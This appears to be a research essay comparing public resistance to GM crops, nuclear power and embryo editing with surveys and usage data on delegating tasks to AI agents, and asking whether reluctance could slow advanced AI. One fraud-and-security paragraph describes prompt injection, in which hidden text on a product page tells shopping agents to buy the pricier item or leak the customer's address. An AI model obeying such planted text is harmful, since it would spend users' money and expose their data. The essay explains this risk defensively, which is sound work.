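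Few couples need embryo editing to avoid disease, because most of those at risk can use embryo testing instead. A 2019 analysis of 19 single-gene disorders, which Undark cites, estimated that fewer than a dozen American births a year are to couples who would almost certainly pass the disorder to every embryo. More parents might want editing for intelligence, but no one knows how to do that yet.

Polls give a confusing picture of public opinion. In a 2020 Pew survey, majorities in all 20 countries approved of gene editing to treat a serious disease a baby would otherwise have at birth, but majorities in 16 of them also called scientific research on gene editing a misuse of technology.

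### What makes opposition last

People may oppose a technology for longer when they cannot see what they gain from it. GM soya tastes the same as ordinary soya, so shoppers notice no benefit. Diabetics benefit directly from insulin made by GM bacteria, and Europeans have used it since the 1980s, even in countries that ban GM crops. But visible benefits do not fully explain which products people accept. GM tomato purée disappeared from British shops even though shoppers could see it was cheaper, and Americans have eaten GM soya for decades without noticing any benefit.

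Refusing a technology is easier when people have an alternative. European food companies could buy ordinary soya, and Italy could import electricity. Ukraine had fewer options. The Nation's *30 Years After the Chernobyl Meltdown* reports that Ukrainians held huge anti-nuclear protests in 1989, but the country needed the energy after independence and came to rely on reactors for more than half its electricity. Japan is a counterexample, because it shut down its reactors after Fukushima even though it had to import expensive fuel to replace them. Robotaxis are another, because they attract passengers who could easily take an ordinary taxi.

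**Veto points.** A few governments could block GM approvals for the whole EU, and one paragraph in a spending bill applies to every American fertility clinic. But central decisions can also be reversed. Sweden voted in 1980 to phase out nuclear power, and its parliament then set a 2010 deadline, yet six reactors still operate there. Local vetoes can also do lasting damage. Benson found that nuclear plants tend to cost more in democracies whose regional and local governments have more power. Robotaxi companies are less vulnerable to local vetoes because they can move their cars to another city, whereas a reactor stays in one place for decades.

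These technologies raised fears of irreversible harm because GM pollen can spread, nuclear waste stays radioactive for millennia, and edited genes pass to descendants. Healthy births relieved much of the early fear about IVF, but decades of eating GM food without proven harm to health have not had the same effect in Europe. People may find a healthy baby more convincing than a long absence of proven harm.

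Indian campaigners fought insect-resistant GM varieties of both cotton and aubergine. Farmers were already growing the cotton illegally when the government approved it in 2002, and it now covers more than 90% of India's cotton land. The government suspended the aubergine in 2010, before farmers had grown it commercially, and kept it suspended for well over a decade. Aubergine is also more controversial than cotton because people eat it. Still, the comparison suggests that organised opponents have more success against a technology that has no users to defend it. IVF, by contrast, had such users when Alabama's clinics stopped treatment in 2024.

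Public refusal seems to last longest when a technology needs official approval before anyone can use it and most voters lose little by going without it. New medicines also need approval, but patients press for them. British IVF needed no licence in 1978, so opponents would have had to get a ban passed. Japan is an exception, which suggests that a severe accident can lead voters to refuse a technology even when they lose a lot without it.

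### Whether the technologies moved elsewhere

European opposition moved most GM farming to other continents without stopping it. By 2019, farmers in 29 countries were growing GM crops on about 190 million hectares. The EU imports large amounts of GM soya for animal feed. Meat, milk and eggs from animals fed on it need no GM label, so many Europeans who would refuse GM food consume it indirectly.

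Opposition had a wider effect on wheat. The seed company Monsanto abandoned its GM wheat in 2004 after North American farmers worried about losing customers in Europe and Japan. No country approved a GM wheat for cultivation until Argentina did in 2020. Importers who refuse a crop can therefore stop its adoption in countries where it is legal, if farmers there depend on exports.

Nuclear construction shifted towards Asia. World nuclear capacity kept rising after Chernobyl, though more slowly, according to GZERO Media (2026). Of the 51 reactors that Makarin and colleagues count as under construction in 2019, only five were in the United States or western and central Europe. Recent Chinese reactors took four to six years to build.

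Embryo editing could also move to countries with weaker rules. Preventive has considered working in the United Arab Emirates. Three-person IVF, which uses a donor's egg to avoid certain inherited diseases, is a close precedent. American law prohibits it, but clinics in countries without regulation now offer it routinely, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's summary of an investigation by the medical news site STAT.

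### Estimates for the three cases

For GM maize, the adoption threshold used here is a tenth of maize land. Spain reached it in 2004, six years after the EU approved the GM maize MON810, but the EU as a whole still has not. If other countries would have kept pace with Spain, the delay is at least 22 years. At the 2013 peak, GM maize covered 1.5% of the EU's maize land, about 95% below Spain's 31%. That gap is an upper limit on the share of users lost, because the insects that MON810 kills are a bigger problem in Spain than in much of Europe.

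| Case | Years lost to refusal | Users lost | Who refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GM maize in the EU | At least 22 | Up to 95% of expected planting | Mainly national governments |
| Nuclear power in Austria | Up to 48 | All | Voters |
| Nuclear power in Italy | Up to 39 | All | Voters, then the government |
| Fifth Finnish reactor | Up to 9 | None in the end | Parliament |
| Embryo editing for disease | None yet | None yet | Legislators in at least 70 countries |

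The Austrian and Italian figures run to 2026 and are upper limits, because the original reactors might have closed by now and high costs might have discouraged new ones. Worldwide, even the lower of Makarin and colleagues' estimates for democracies implies about 360 missing reactors by 2020 (0.7 a year in each of 15 countries for 34 years), compared with 441 in operation. The missing reactors would be 45% of the expected total. Public reluctance probably accounts for much less, since costs had ended American orders before Chernobyl and lobbying by competitors may explain part of the decline afterwards.

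Bans on embryo editing have not yet delayed its use, because the technology has never been ready. If it becomes safe by 2030 and the bans remain, the delay will start then. In the United States, the bans would at first affect fewer than a dozen births a year, unless companies also learned to edit embryos for traits such as intelligence.

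## AI agents: what people say they will delegate and what they delegate

Unlike edited embryos, AI agents are legal almost everywhere and already on sale, so their spread depends more on what people and firms choose. Users also choose how much autonomy to give an agent. For example, a car insurance agent can recommend a cheaper policy and let the user make the switch. It can instead fill in the forms and wait for her approval, or switch policies by itself under rules she set in advance and tell her afterwards.

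Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), had the research firm Yonder survey 5,026 adults with bank accounts in April 2026 for its *AI Consumer Research*. Each person read about one financial task and said whether they would use AI that advised them, AI that acted with their permission each time, and AI that acted alone.

| Task | Would use AI that advises | Would use AI that acts with permission | Would use AI that acts alone |
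|---|---|---|---|
| Managing insurance | 46% | 39% | 24% |
| Switching financial products | 39% | 31% | 21% |
| Borrowing and credit | 35% | 31% | 21% |
| Saving and investing | 34% | 28% | 20% |
| Moving money between accounts | 24% | 21% | 16% |
| All tasks | 36% | 30% | 20% |

Across all tasks, 52% of people would not use AI even for advice. Refusals rose by only 16 points, to 68%, when the AI acted alone, so most of them were not about autonomy. The task also mattered a great deal. As many people would let AI manage their insurance alone as would accept its advice about moving money between accounts. Everyone saw the versions in order of increasing autonomy, which may have made the fully autonomous one seem more alarming than it would have by itself.

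Other British surveys found similar caution. In December 2025, 72% of Britons told YouGov that they would not trust AI to act for them without approval. Only 14% told the consulting firm EY (2026) that they would be comfortable relying on fully autonomous systems.

### Why surveys about shopping agents disagree

The research firm Gartner (2026) asked 322 Americans in January 2026 whether they would let AI make purchase decisions. Willingness was highest for inexpensive goods such as household supplies, at 11%. Yet ConsumerAffairs (2026) reports a survey by Croud, a marketing agency, in which 69% of Americans said they would let AI buy something without approving the transaction themselves.

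Much of the gap comes from the difference between letting an agent pay and letting it choose. An agent that reorders a shopper's usual detergent makes the payment on its own but doesn't choose the product. Croud counted anyone who would accept such a reorder, while Gartner asked about handing over the decision itself. *Shopping with AI* (Wilson, 2026) reports polls by the research firm Ipsos that asked Americans how AI should pick products. About 62% wanted it to stick to brands they already bought or a list they had supplied, and 24% would let it choose the best option.

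Ipsos also found that 15% of Americans would give AI full autonomy to make purchases. About another 37% (557 people, in a sample that Practical Ecommerce gives as 1,500 adults) would let it buy depending on the product or the price. Roughly half would therefore let an agent buy something without asking first, but nearly half of those with conditions would set the limit below $50.

Accenture, a consulting firm, found a similar pattern in a much larger survey, of 25,590 people in 16 countries (Wright, Oteh and colleagues, 2026, *Talk to my AI agent*). Three-quarters would have an agent carry out set tasks, such as organising a return. About 32% would let it choose a product but would approve the payment themselves, and 9% would let it choose and pay on its own within limits. That last share ranged from 12.5% for recurring services such as insurance to 7% for travel.

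YouGov surveyed 1,000 Americans with the help of a Visa executive, and 42% said they were likely to let AI buy things for them. Of those, 81% would not be comfortable with it spending more than $100 without authorisation. That leaves about 8% of Americans (19% of 42%) who would let an agent make a larger purchase alone. The stricter questions produced fairly similar results, with 8% to 15% of people willing to give an agent real freedom to choose or spend.

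Younger people are much more willing to delegate purchases to AI agents. Practical Ecommerce reports that 27% of Generation Z, born from 1997 to 2012, would let an agent choose and buy without their approval, compared with 4% of Generation X and younger baby boomers. If young people keep these attitudes as they age, acceptance will rise over decades as they replace older adults.

### Sponsors and samples

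Most of these surveys come from companies with a commercial interest in the subject. Accenture advises retailers on selling to agents, and Visa earns money when people pay by card. Accenture's report opens by saying that 74% of people would trust a personal agent more than their best friend to make a purchase for them, although only 9% would let one buy on its own.

Other survey sponsors benefit from worry about agents. *US consumers embrace AI agents but fear money risk* (Bacudo, 2026) describes a survey of 2,026 Americans by SEON, which sells fraud prevention. Half were uncomfortable with an agent using their card details, even for a purchase they had requested. SEON also reported that 68% used an "AI agent" every week. That is hard to believe, because only about half of American adults told the Pew Research Center in February 2026 that they used chatbots at all. Many of SEON's respondents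 must have counted a chatbot as an agent.

Gartner's 11% figure comes from 322 people, so even if they were a random sample, the margin of error would be more than three percentage points either way. The FCA's survey is more useful because it is larger, describes each product in detail and comes from a body that sells neither agents nor protection against them. But it covers only finance in Britain.

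Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* surveyed 5,154 adults in the summer of 2026 about what AI should be allowed to decide about other people. Fewer than one in ten would let AI decide alone who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or an earlier date for a medical procedure. About half (45% to 54%, depending on the decision) would keep AI out of these decisions altogether. A person who lets an agent buy her groceries may still object to a bank's agent refusing her a loan, because she chose the first agent and can stop using it.

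### Purchases people say an agent has made

Far fewer people have let an agent buy something than say they would. Chain Store Age's *Consumer use of Agentic AI shopping assistants lags interest* reports surveys by Radial, a logistics company, in which 58% of respondents were open to ordering through an AI assistant and 6% had done so. In March 2026, Ipsos surveyed 7,954 people across 15 countries, all of whom had heard of AI tools. Wilson reports that 9% had let AI purchase items automatically, 24% would consider it and 52% would not.

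Even the low figures for delegation may be too high. CXM's *Consumers Are Already Letting AI Make Decisions for Them, EY Finds* describes a survey of more than 18,000 people in 23 countries and territories, 10% of whom said an agent had bought something for them in the past six months. But 9% also said they had used a self-driving vehicle or autonomous taxi, though only a small number of cities had such taxis. Some of them were probably thinking of driver assistance, and some respondents may similarly have counted an ordinary subscription as a purchase by an agent.

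In China, 66% of the people Ipsos surveyed had let AI buy things automatically or would consider it, compared with 16% in Japan. The share who had done so was 21% in China, 24% in India and 2–4% in the most cautious countries. Trust in how companies handle data varies similarly across countries, but Chinese and Indian shoppers may also have better shopping agents available, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference is due to attitudes.

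Limited access, as well as reluctance, contributes to the gap between willingness and use. Shops have only recently built AI tools into their websites, and some keep other companies' agents out. Amazon blocks outside shopping agents, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026), so customers can't use their own agents there even if they trust them.

### What programmers let Claude Code do

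A developer's records of how people use its agent are better evidence of behaviour than people's memories. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions with the company's models, many of them in Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch on automatic approval.

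People with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved all of the agent's actions in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the agent's work between a user's message and its next stop. Anthropic attributes these differences to beginners checking each step in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

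These figures do not prove that experience makes people more trusting, because the heaviest users may have been unusually keen on automation from the start. The users in this analysis had signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published its study on 18 February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. If 20% of newcomers always approved automatically, the rest never did, and the automatic approvers were 2.7 times as likely to reach 750 sessions, they would make up 40% of the people who got there, even though nobody had changed. The default setting could also make automatic approval rise with experience, since someone who wanted it all along may take weeks to find the option.

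**Deployment overhang** is Anthropic's term for the gap between the autonomy a model could handle and the autonomy it exercises in practice. The main evidence is that the 99.9th-percentile turn length rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. The increase was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic infers that existing models could already have worked alone for longer.

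But the overhang is a poor measure of reluctance. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, and many were presumably short because the request was small. Claude Code also stops to ask questions, and on complex tasks it does so more often than people interrupt it. Anthropic trains its models to do this, so some of the overhang reflects the developer's decision. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users doubled in about a month. This shows how newcomers can change such figures without anyone's attitude changing.

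Programming is also easy to delegate. Programmers can test an agent's work and undo most mistakes, which is harder with a medical decision or a payment. Software accounted for nearly half of the actions Anthropic examined among business customers, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent.

Anthropic's later study *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. Each message set off around ten actions, and sometimes more than a hundred, so a programmer may let an agent run dozens of commands unsupervised while she decides what it should build. The study excluded sessions that ran with nobody present, which are a substantial share of use,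 so it probably understates how much people delegate overall.

### Personal agents: Comet, Muse and Dots

There is less evidence about agents for everyday life. *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) studied Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent from the AI company Perplexity. According to Anthropic, people used it mostly for productivity and learning tasks. An agent can do much of that work without spending money, so heavy use of Comet is compatible with the caution people express about payments.

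Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said on 21 October 2026 that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with Muse, the company's personal agent, in a month and a half (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*). That is about 3% of the two countries' adults, and many more people than most new products reach in their first weeks.

Setting up a Muse account shows only curiosity. The user may never open Muse again, or may use it every day for advice without connecting a bank card. A user who lets it send messages may still read each one before it is sent. Meta could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing the share of accounts still active after a month and the share of purchases that the agent completes without approval.

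OpenAI released its personal agents, called Dots, to higher-paying subscribers in September and to $20-a-month subscribers on 2 December 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. Dots can browse, send email and buy things through any accounts the user connects, and can start doing so without a new request. The wider release will be a better test of people's willingness to delegate, because ordinary subscribers can now get an agent that can act alone. But it is too recent to have produced useful evidence, and subscribing does not by itself show that someone has delegated anything.

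People may extend that control gradually. Webster (2026) writes in *Who Really Wants an AI Personal Assistant?* that consumers hand it over "one key at a time", and that pressure and experience with AI predict who will be ready first.

### Agents at work

Workers often have less choice than consumers. About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60%. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) reports that 53% of employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter, and 16% used it daily. The Census figure can be lower than Gallup's because it counts a five-person bakery and a bank with 50,000 staff as one business each. Some employees also use AI that their firm has never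 formally adopted.

Neither survey measures the use of agents. Both count an employee as a user whether they ask a chatbot to improve an email or supervise ten agents.

Job requirements explain some of this use. In the Rutgers survey, 44% of employed adults used AI for work, up from 32% in late 2024, and 31% said their job required it. If everyone required to use AI did so, they would make up about 70% of those who used it at work. Many of them might have chosen to use it anyway, but treating workplace use as a sign of personal willingness could overstate that willingness considerably.

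Other workplace rules allow agents to draft documents but require a person to approve them. In the United States, a licensed engineer must seal the designs of many structures, and lawyers who sign a court filing vouch for its contents. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they submitted a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented.

A required signature limits how much time an agent can save. Suppose an accountant spends five hours on a tax return, including one hour of final checks before she signs it. If an agent does everything except the checks, she can complete five times as many returns, but a better agent won't increase that number while she still has to spend an hour checking each one. The gain is smaller if she has to redo most of the work to check it. Anthropic leaves open whether other fields will adopt agents as programmers have,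 and notes that the effort of checking an agent's work could slow the growth of trust in law, medicine and finance.

### Experiments on trust in algorithms

Someone who refuses an agent because it makes mistakes is not reluctant in the strict sense, but people sometimes also reject software that outperforms a person. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey offered participants money for accurate forecasts, such as how well business students would perform, and let them choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a person's. Those who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even though they had usually seen it do better than the person. People seemed to lose confidence in the model faster than in a human who made similar or larger mistakes.

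This comes close to strict reluctance, because the model worked, cost nothing and was legal. But giving people a little control removed much of the reluctance. In a 2018 follow-up by the same researchers, about a third of participants chose to use a model when they could not change its forecasts, and about three-quarters chose to use it when they could adjust each forecast slightly. An agent with an approval button or a spending limit may therefore attract many people who would refuse one that acts alone.

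Other experiments found no general aversion to algorithms. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore showed in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019) that people gave more weight to the same numerical advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Their participants mostly had not seen the algorithm make a mistake, which may explain why the results differ from those of experiments that found aversion. Noah Castelo and colleagues found in 2019 that people trusted algorithms less with tasks that seemed subjective. That fits Accenture's finding that people are more willing to delegate insurance than holidays. None of these experiments gave software access to a participant's bank account, so they are only indirect evidence about agents.

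### Reasons for caution

Many people who insist on approving an agent's actions have good reason to. Suppose a check takes one minute, which the user values at 33 cents, and catches every error. Letting the agent buy alone is worthwhile only if the chance of a mistake times its cost is below 33 cents. If there is no refund, the error rate must be below 0.8% for a $40 purchase and below 0.08% for a $400 purchase. If the buyer can return the item and loses only $5 worth of time, the error rate can be as high as 6.6%. Low spending limits are therefore sensible for anyone who does not know how often the agent is wrong.

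Some people are more willing to let an AI agent shop for them if they can return what it buys. Retail Dive reports a survey by RTB House, an advertising company, in which about a third of American millennials said they would let an agent buy items within a $250 budget. The share rose to 42% with a right to return purchases within seven days. Those who changed their answer were evidently cautious rather than unwilling, though most respondents still refused.

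Agents' track records also give users reason for concern. Chain Store Age reports research by the agency Horizon Media in which 40% of automated purchases led to a negative experience. Gartner found that 54% of people who had used AI while shopping for a recent purchase said they had to double-check all the information it gave them. Checking can cancel out the time saved. In coding, Anthropic's June study rated how well each user understood the task and found that novices at least partly achieved their aim in 77% of sessions, compared with 91–92% for people with intermediate skill or better. Novices are also less able to spot errors, so they have more reason than experts to supervise an agent closely.

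**Fraud and security.** An agent that reads web pages can mistake a stranger's text for an instruction from its owner, a problem called prompt injection. For example, a dishonest seller might hide a sentence on a product page telling agents to buy the expensive version or forward the customer's address. The danger grows when the same agent can also see private email and spend money. In the FCA's survey, 62% were highly concerned that AI in financial services would increase fraud or scams, and 68% that it would lead to misuse of their data. According to King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026), 42% of people deliberately limit their use of AI, mainly because of privacy and security.

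Anthropic used Claude to classify nearly a million actions by business customers' agents. Claude classified 0.8% of them, or about 8,000, as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Eighty percent of the actions appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Claude tended to overestimate human involvement.

It is often unclear who would pay for an agent's mistake. American law limits a credit-card holder's loss from unauthorised use to $50, but a shopper who gave an agent her card may have authorised whatever it buys. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares, and rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. That decision concerned a company's own chatbot, so it doesn't settle who pays when a customer's agent, built by another company, misreads a shop's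 website.

The public is also divided over who should be mainly responsible for an unwanted purchase. When YouGov asked likely users, 33% chose the company offering the AI service, 28% the user and 22% the AI developer. Some people are also willing to delegate because they wrongly believe the law protects them. Among people who use AI at least monthly, the FCA found that 51% of those who trusted AI not to mislead them and to admit ignorance were likely to use a financial agent that acts alone, compared with 21% of those who didn't trust AI in this way. The trusting group was also more likely to think they could complain if advice from a general-purpose chatbot went wrong (39% compared with 18%). Britain has no formal route for such complaints, so people might be less willing to delegate if they were better informed about the law.

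### How much of the refusal is reluctance

The FCA's survey gives a rough idea of how much refusal would remain if agents worked well and the law protected their users. Respondents could choose from 12 things that might make them more likely to use AI for their money. The most popular were clear rules protecting them if something went wrong (32%) and a proven record of accuracy (30%), but 24% chose none, which the FCA takes to mean that nothing would persuade them. If all of them were among the 68% who would not use AI that acts alone, they would make up about a third of that group.

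The true share could be higher, because someone who becomes more likely to use an agent may still decide against it. When the FCA asked about barriers, 42% said they preferred to discuss money with a human, and 42% said they could manage without help. Preferring a human is reluctance in the strict sense, but people who manage well alone may gain too little from an agent to bother using one. The share of British adults who are strictly reluctant to let AI act alone with money could therefore be as low as a quarter or closer to half.

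## Whether public reluctance can slow the development of advanced AI

Public reluctance can slow the development of advanced AI only indirectly, for example by reducing laboratories' income or leading to legal restrictions. People who won't let an agent spend their money limit how widely agents are used, but laboratories don't need their permission to train stronger models. How much public reluctance matters depends on whether AI's main effects will come from wide use or from a few companies that use AI to build better AI.

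### The case that slow adoption protects society

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's main effects to come from wide use. *AI as Normal Technology*, their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, describes four steps: invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion. Invention produces a new method, such as the large language model, and innovation turns it into a product, such as a program that drafts legal letters. Each step takes time, so a sudden advance in methods need not cause a sudden change in the economy.

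Safety concerns slow the adoption of AI most where mistakes have serious consequences. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help give an early warning. Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave, in fields such as criminal justice and insurance, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods.

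Organisations are slow to adopt AI for reasons other than public reluctance. Much of the knowledge in a firm is not written down, so an AI system may have to learn the work separately in each firm, and privacy rules may prevent the system's developer from getting useful data.

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI's benefits and risks both come mainly from deployment. If so, slow adoption protects society, because hospitals and regulators can discover a failure like Epic's while few patients depend on the product. Most of this slowness has causes other than reluctance in the strict sense, but public reluctance can add to it by leading to stricter laws or professional rules.

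Narayanan and Kapoor, in their November 2026 essay with Bommasani, take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended tasks. When they had frontier agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the results. They also point out that even if AI discovers drugs faster, clinical trials will still take years. They want to find out whether testing could be quicker, so they do not treat today's delays as permanent.

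### AI research inside the laboratories

*AI 2027*, a scenario that a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes how AI progress could accelerate without consumer acceptance. A fictional company keeps its strongest models for its own researchers, who use them to build better models faster. To continue, the company needs only money, chips, electricity, staff and the legal freedom to do so.

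METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Lorica's summary of the findings, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. On those figures, the pace without that help would have been about 1.2 times the old one.

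The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on the analysis, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Most of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, where Kapoor and colleagues agree that progress has been rapid. Outsiders can't check much of this evidence because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

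The public sees little of this progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that progress could look fairly steady from released models alone, and the acceleration is clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, cites an estimate that research in the *AI 2027* scenario reaches the present speed-up around March 2027, so Anthropic is about five months ahead of it.

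In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) thinks the whole dispute depends on whether AI can learn to do everything people can do. Many people accept that it soon will but still expect little immediate danger. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) suspects that they expect the physical world to change slowly even after AI can do all of scientists' intellectual work, because factories, trials and permits would still limit the speed of change.

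Public reluctance could slow AI's capabilities directly if laboratories need to learn from users. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) quotes Tom Reed's argument that, outside coding, most of the data needed for superintelligence will come only from using AI throughout the economy. ronbodkin also models a related problem, AI's ability to judge whether a good test score reflects real usefulness. In the model, AI that outperforms top experts arrives in February 2029 if that ability improves slowly, and in June 2027 if it improves as fast as AI's other research skills. The 20-month difference roughly indicates how much could depend on feedback from real work.

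But laboratories could get that feedback without the public's acceptance. theahura suggests that they could pay people to record themselves doing a job and train the next model on the recordings. This could work even if most people disapproved, as long as enough workers were willing.

### Revenue and computing power

Customers help pay for the chips that train new models. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd estimates that the revenue of frontier companies other than Google grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at a rate of eightfold a year in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. Because Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, consumers' reluctance had the least effect on the revenue that was growing fastest.

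OpenAI's revenue growth has since slowed. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026). Public reluctance is only one possible reason, since competition and falling prices can also slow revenue growth.

OpenAI also relies heavily on investors. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter* (November 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, so customers covered a little under half of its costs. If investors decided that most people would never use agents, they could force the company to cut spending long before its sales fell. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that investment depends so much on momentum and market mood that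 a pause would probably turn into an AI winter, a long period of little funding. Waymo's investors, however, have kept funding it through years of polls in which most people were afraid to ride.

A simple calculation shows how large a fall in spending would have to be. ronbodkin's model assumes that computing power grows by about 180% a year, which means it multiplies by 2.8. If reluctance removes a share x of it and growth then continues at the same rate, the delay in reaching any given amount is

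delay in years = ln[1/(1 − x)]/ln 2.8

| Share of computing power lost | Delay |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 months |
| 20% | 2.6 months |
| 50% | 8.1 months |
| 64% | 12 months |

The delay would be longer if reluctance also reduced the growth rate. If computing power grows 2.8-fold each year, an eightfold increase takes two years, but if it only doubles each year, the same increase takes three. But a company that loses customers can move the chips that served them to research. Consumers' refusal could then speed up research until the company ran short of money.

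### Opposition to data centres

*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that data centres featured prominently in major races before the November 2026 midterm elections. Local opponents had already blocked $18 billion of American projects and delayed another $46 billion between May 2024 and March 2025, according to Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks such disputes.

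Many of these projects later continued in some form. In August 2025, Tucson's city council voted unanimously against bringing a large proposed data centre into the city, but the developer continued with a changed design outside the city limits. That October, Microsoft gave up a site in Caledonia, Wisconsin, after residents objected, and said it would look for another in the region. Companies can also build abroad, as OpenAI and its partners are doing in Abu Dhabi.

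A council's veto has less effect on a data centre, which can be built elsewhere, than on a taxi service, which has to operate where its passengers live. If a company approaches ten towns and each independently has a 70% chance of refusing, the chance that all ten refuse is about 3% (0.7¹⁰). However, the largest companies need many sites with plenty of electricity, and a statewide moratorium could remove dozens at once. If opposition permanently removed a fifth of planned computing power, it would delay the development of advanced AI by about 2.6 months.

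These disputes are also poor evidence of reluctance to use AI, since people who use chatbots every day may still vote against a data centre near their homes. Residents usually complain about electricity bills, water, noise and lost farmland, and would have similar complaints about other large industrial buildings.

### Voters and the proposed ban on superintelligence

AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% of 2,140 American adults surveyed in September thought AI was developing too quickly, while only 8% thought it was developing too slowly. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) thought it was too fast.

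More Americans want AI development to slow down than to stop. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which offered four options, 47% of adults wanted American companies to slow down, and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted slower development but not a halt. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI down. People who want a safety evaluation first are not necessarily reluctant in the strict sense.

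The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, goes further than most people seem to want. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026) reports that it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause the development of advanced AI. Yet Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reports support from more than two-thirds of voters. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports another survey, in which over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. The 68% is more than double Quinnipiac's 30%, so many of the bill's supporters may want a slowdown more than they want the pause it contains.

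The bill has not become law, and the American system makes it hard to pass. European governments could keep out genetically modified crops by withholding approval, but American laboratories need no general licence to train a model. Opponents therefore have to get a new law through both houses of Congress and past the president, and Ortutay and Sanders report that Trump opposes slowing AI because China might gain an advantage. Voters also have no obvious party to support on the issue. In the AP-NORC survey, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% the Republicans, and 39% neither.

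A serious accident could change this quickly, as it did for nuclear power in Italy and Japan. Jurkovic thinks lobbying for a federal pause is promising only if there is an incident about ten times as severe as the Hugging Face security incident, which Sinha lists among the causes of September's public alarm. He considers California a better prospect because the state could pass a law or issue an executive order within 6 to 12 months.

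Casar has also called for a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. Unlike a consumer boycott, this ban would cover work inside laboratories. But inspectors would need access to private computers and research records, and METR's experience suggests that companies would resist publication of much of what the inspectors found.

### Staff who object or leave

Researchers can refuse to do work that the public never sees. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could "kill us all by the end of the decade", a remark that Sinha quotes. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left by early October, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*. These departures attracted attention, but there is no sign that either delayed a model.

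Employees have more power when they act together. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the American military, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse, but the Pentagon continued the project with other companies. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Sam Altman as chief executive, and he returned within days. A similar threat over safety could stop a training run, but most of the staff would have to join it.

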